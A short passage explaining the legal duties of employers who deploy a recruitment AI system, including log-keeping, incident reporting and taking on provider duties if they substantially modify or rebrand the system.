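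Employers must also follow the instructions for use, keep the logs they control and inform the provider immediately of a serious incident. If an employer changes the system substantially or sells it under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The recruitment company must then give the employer the technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing that it needs to comply.
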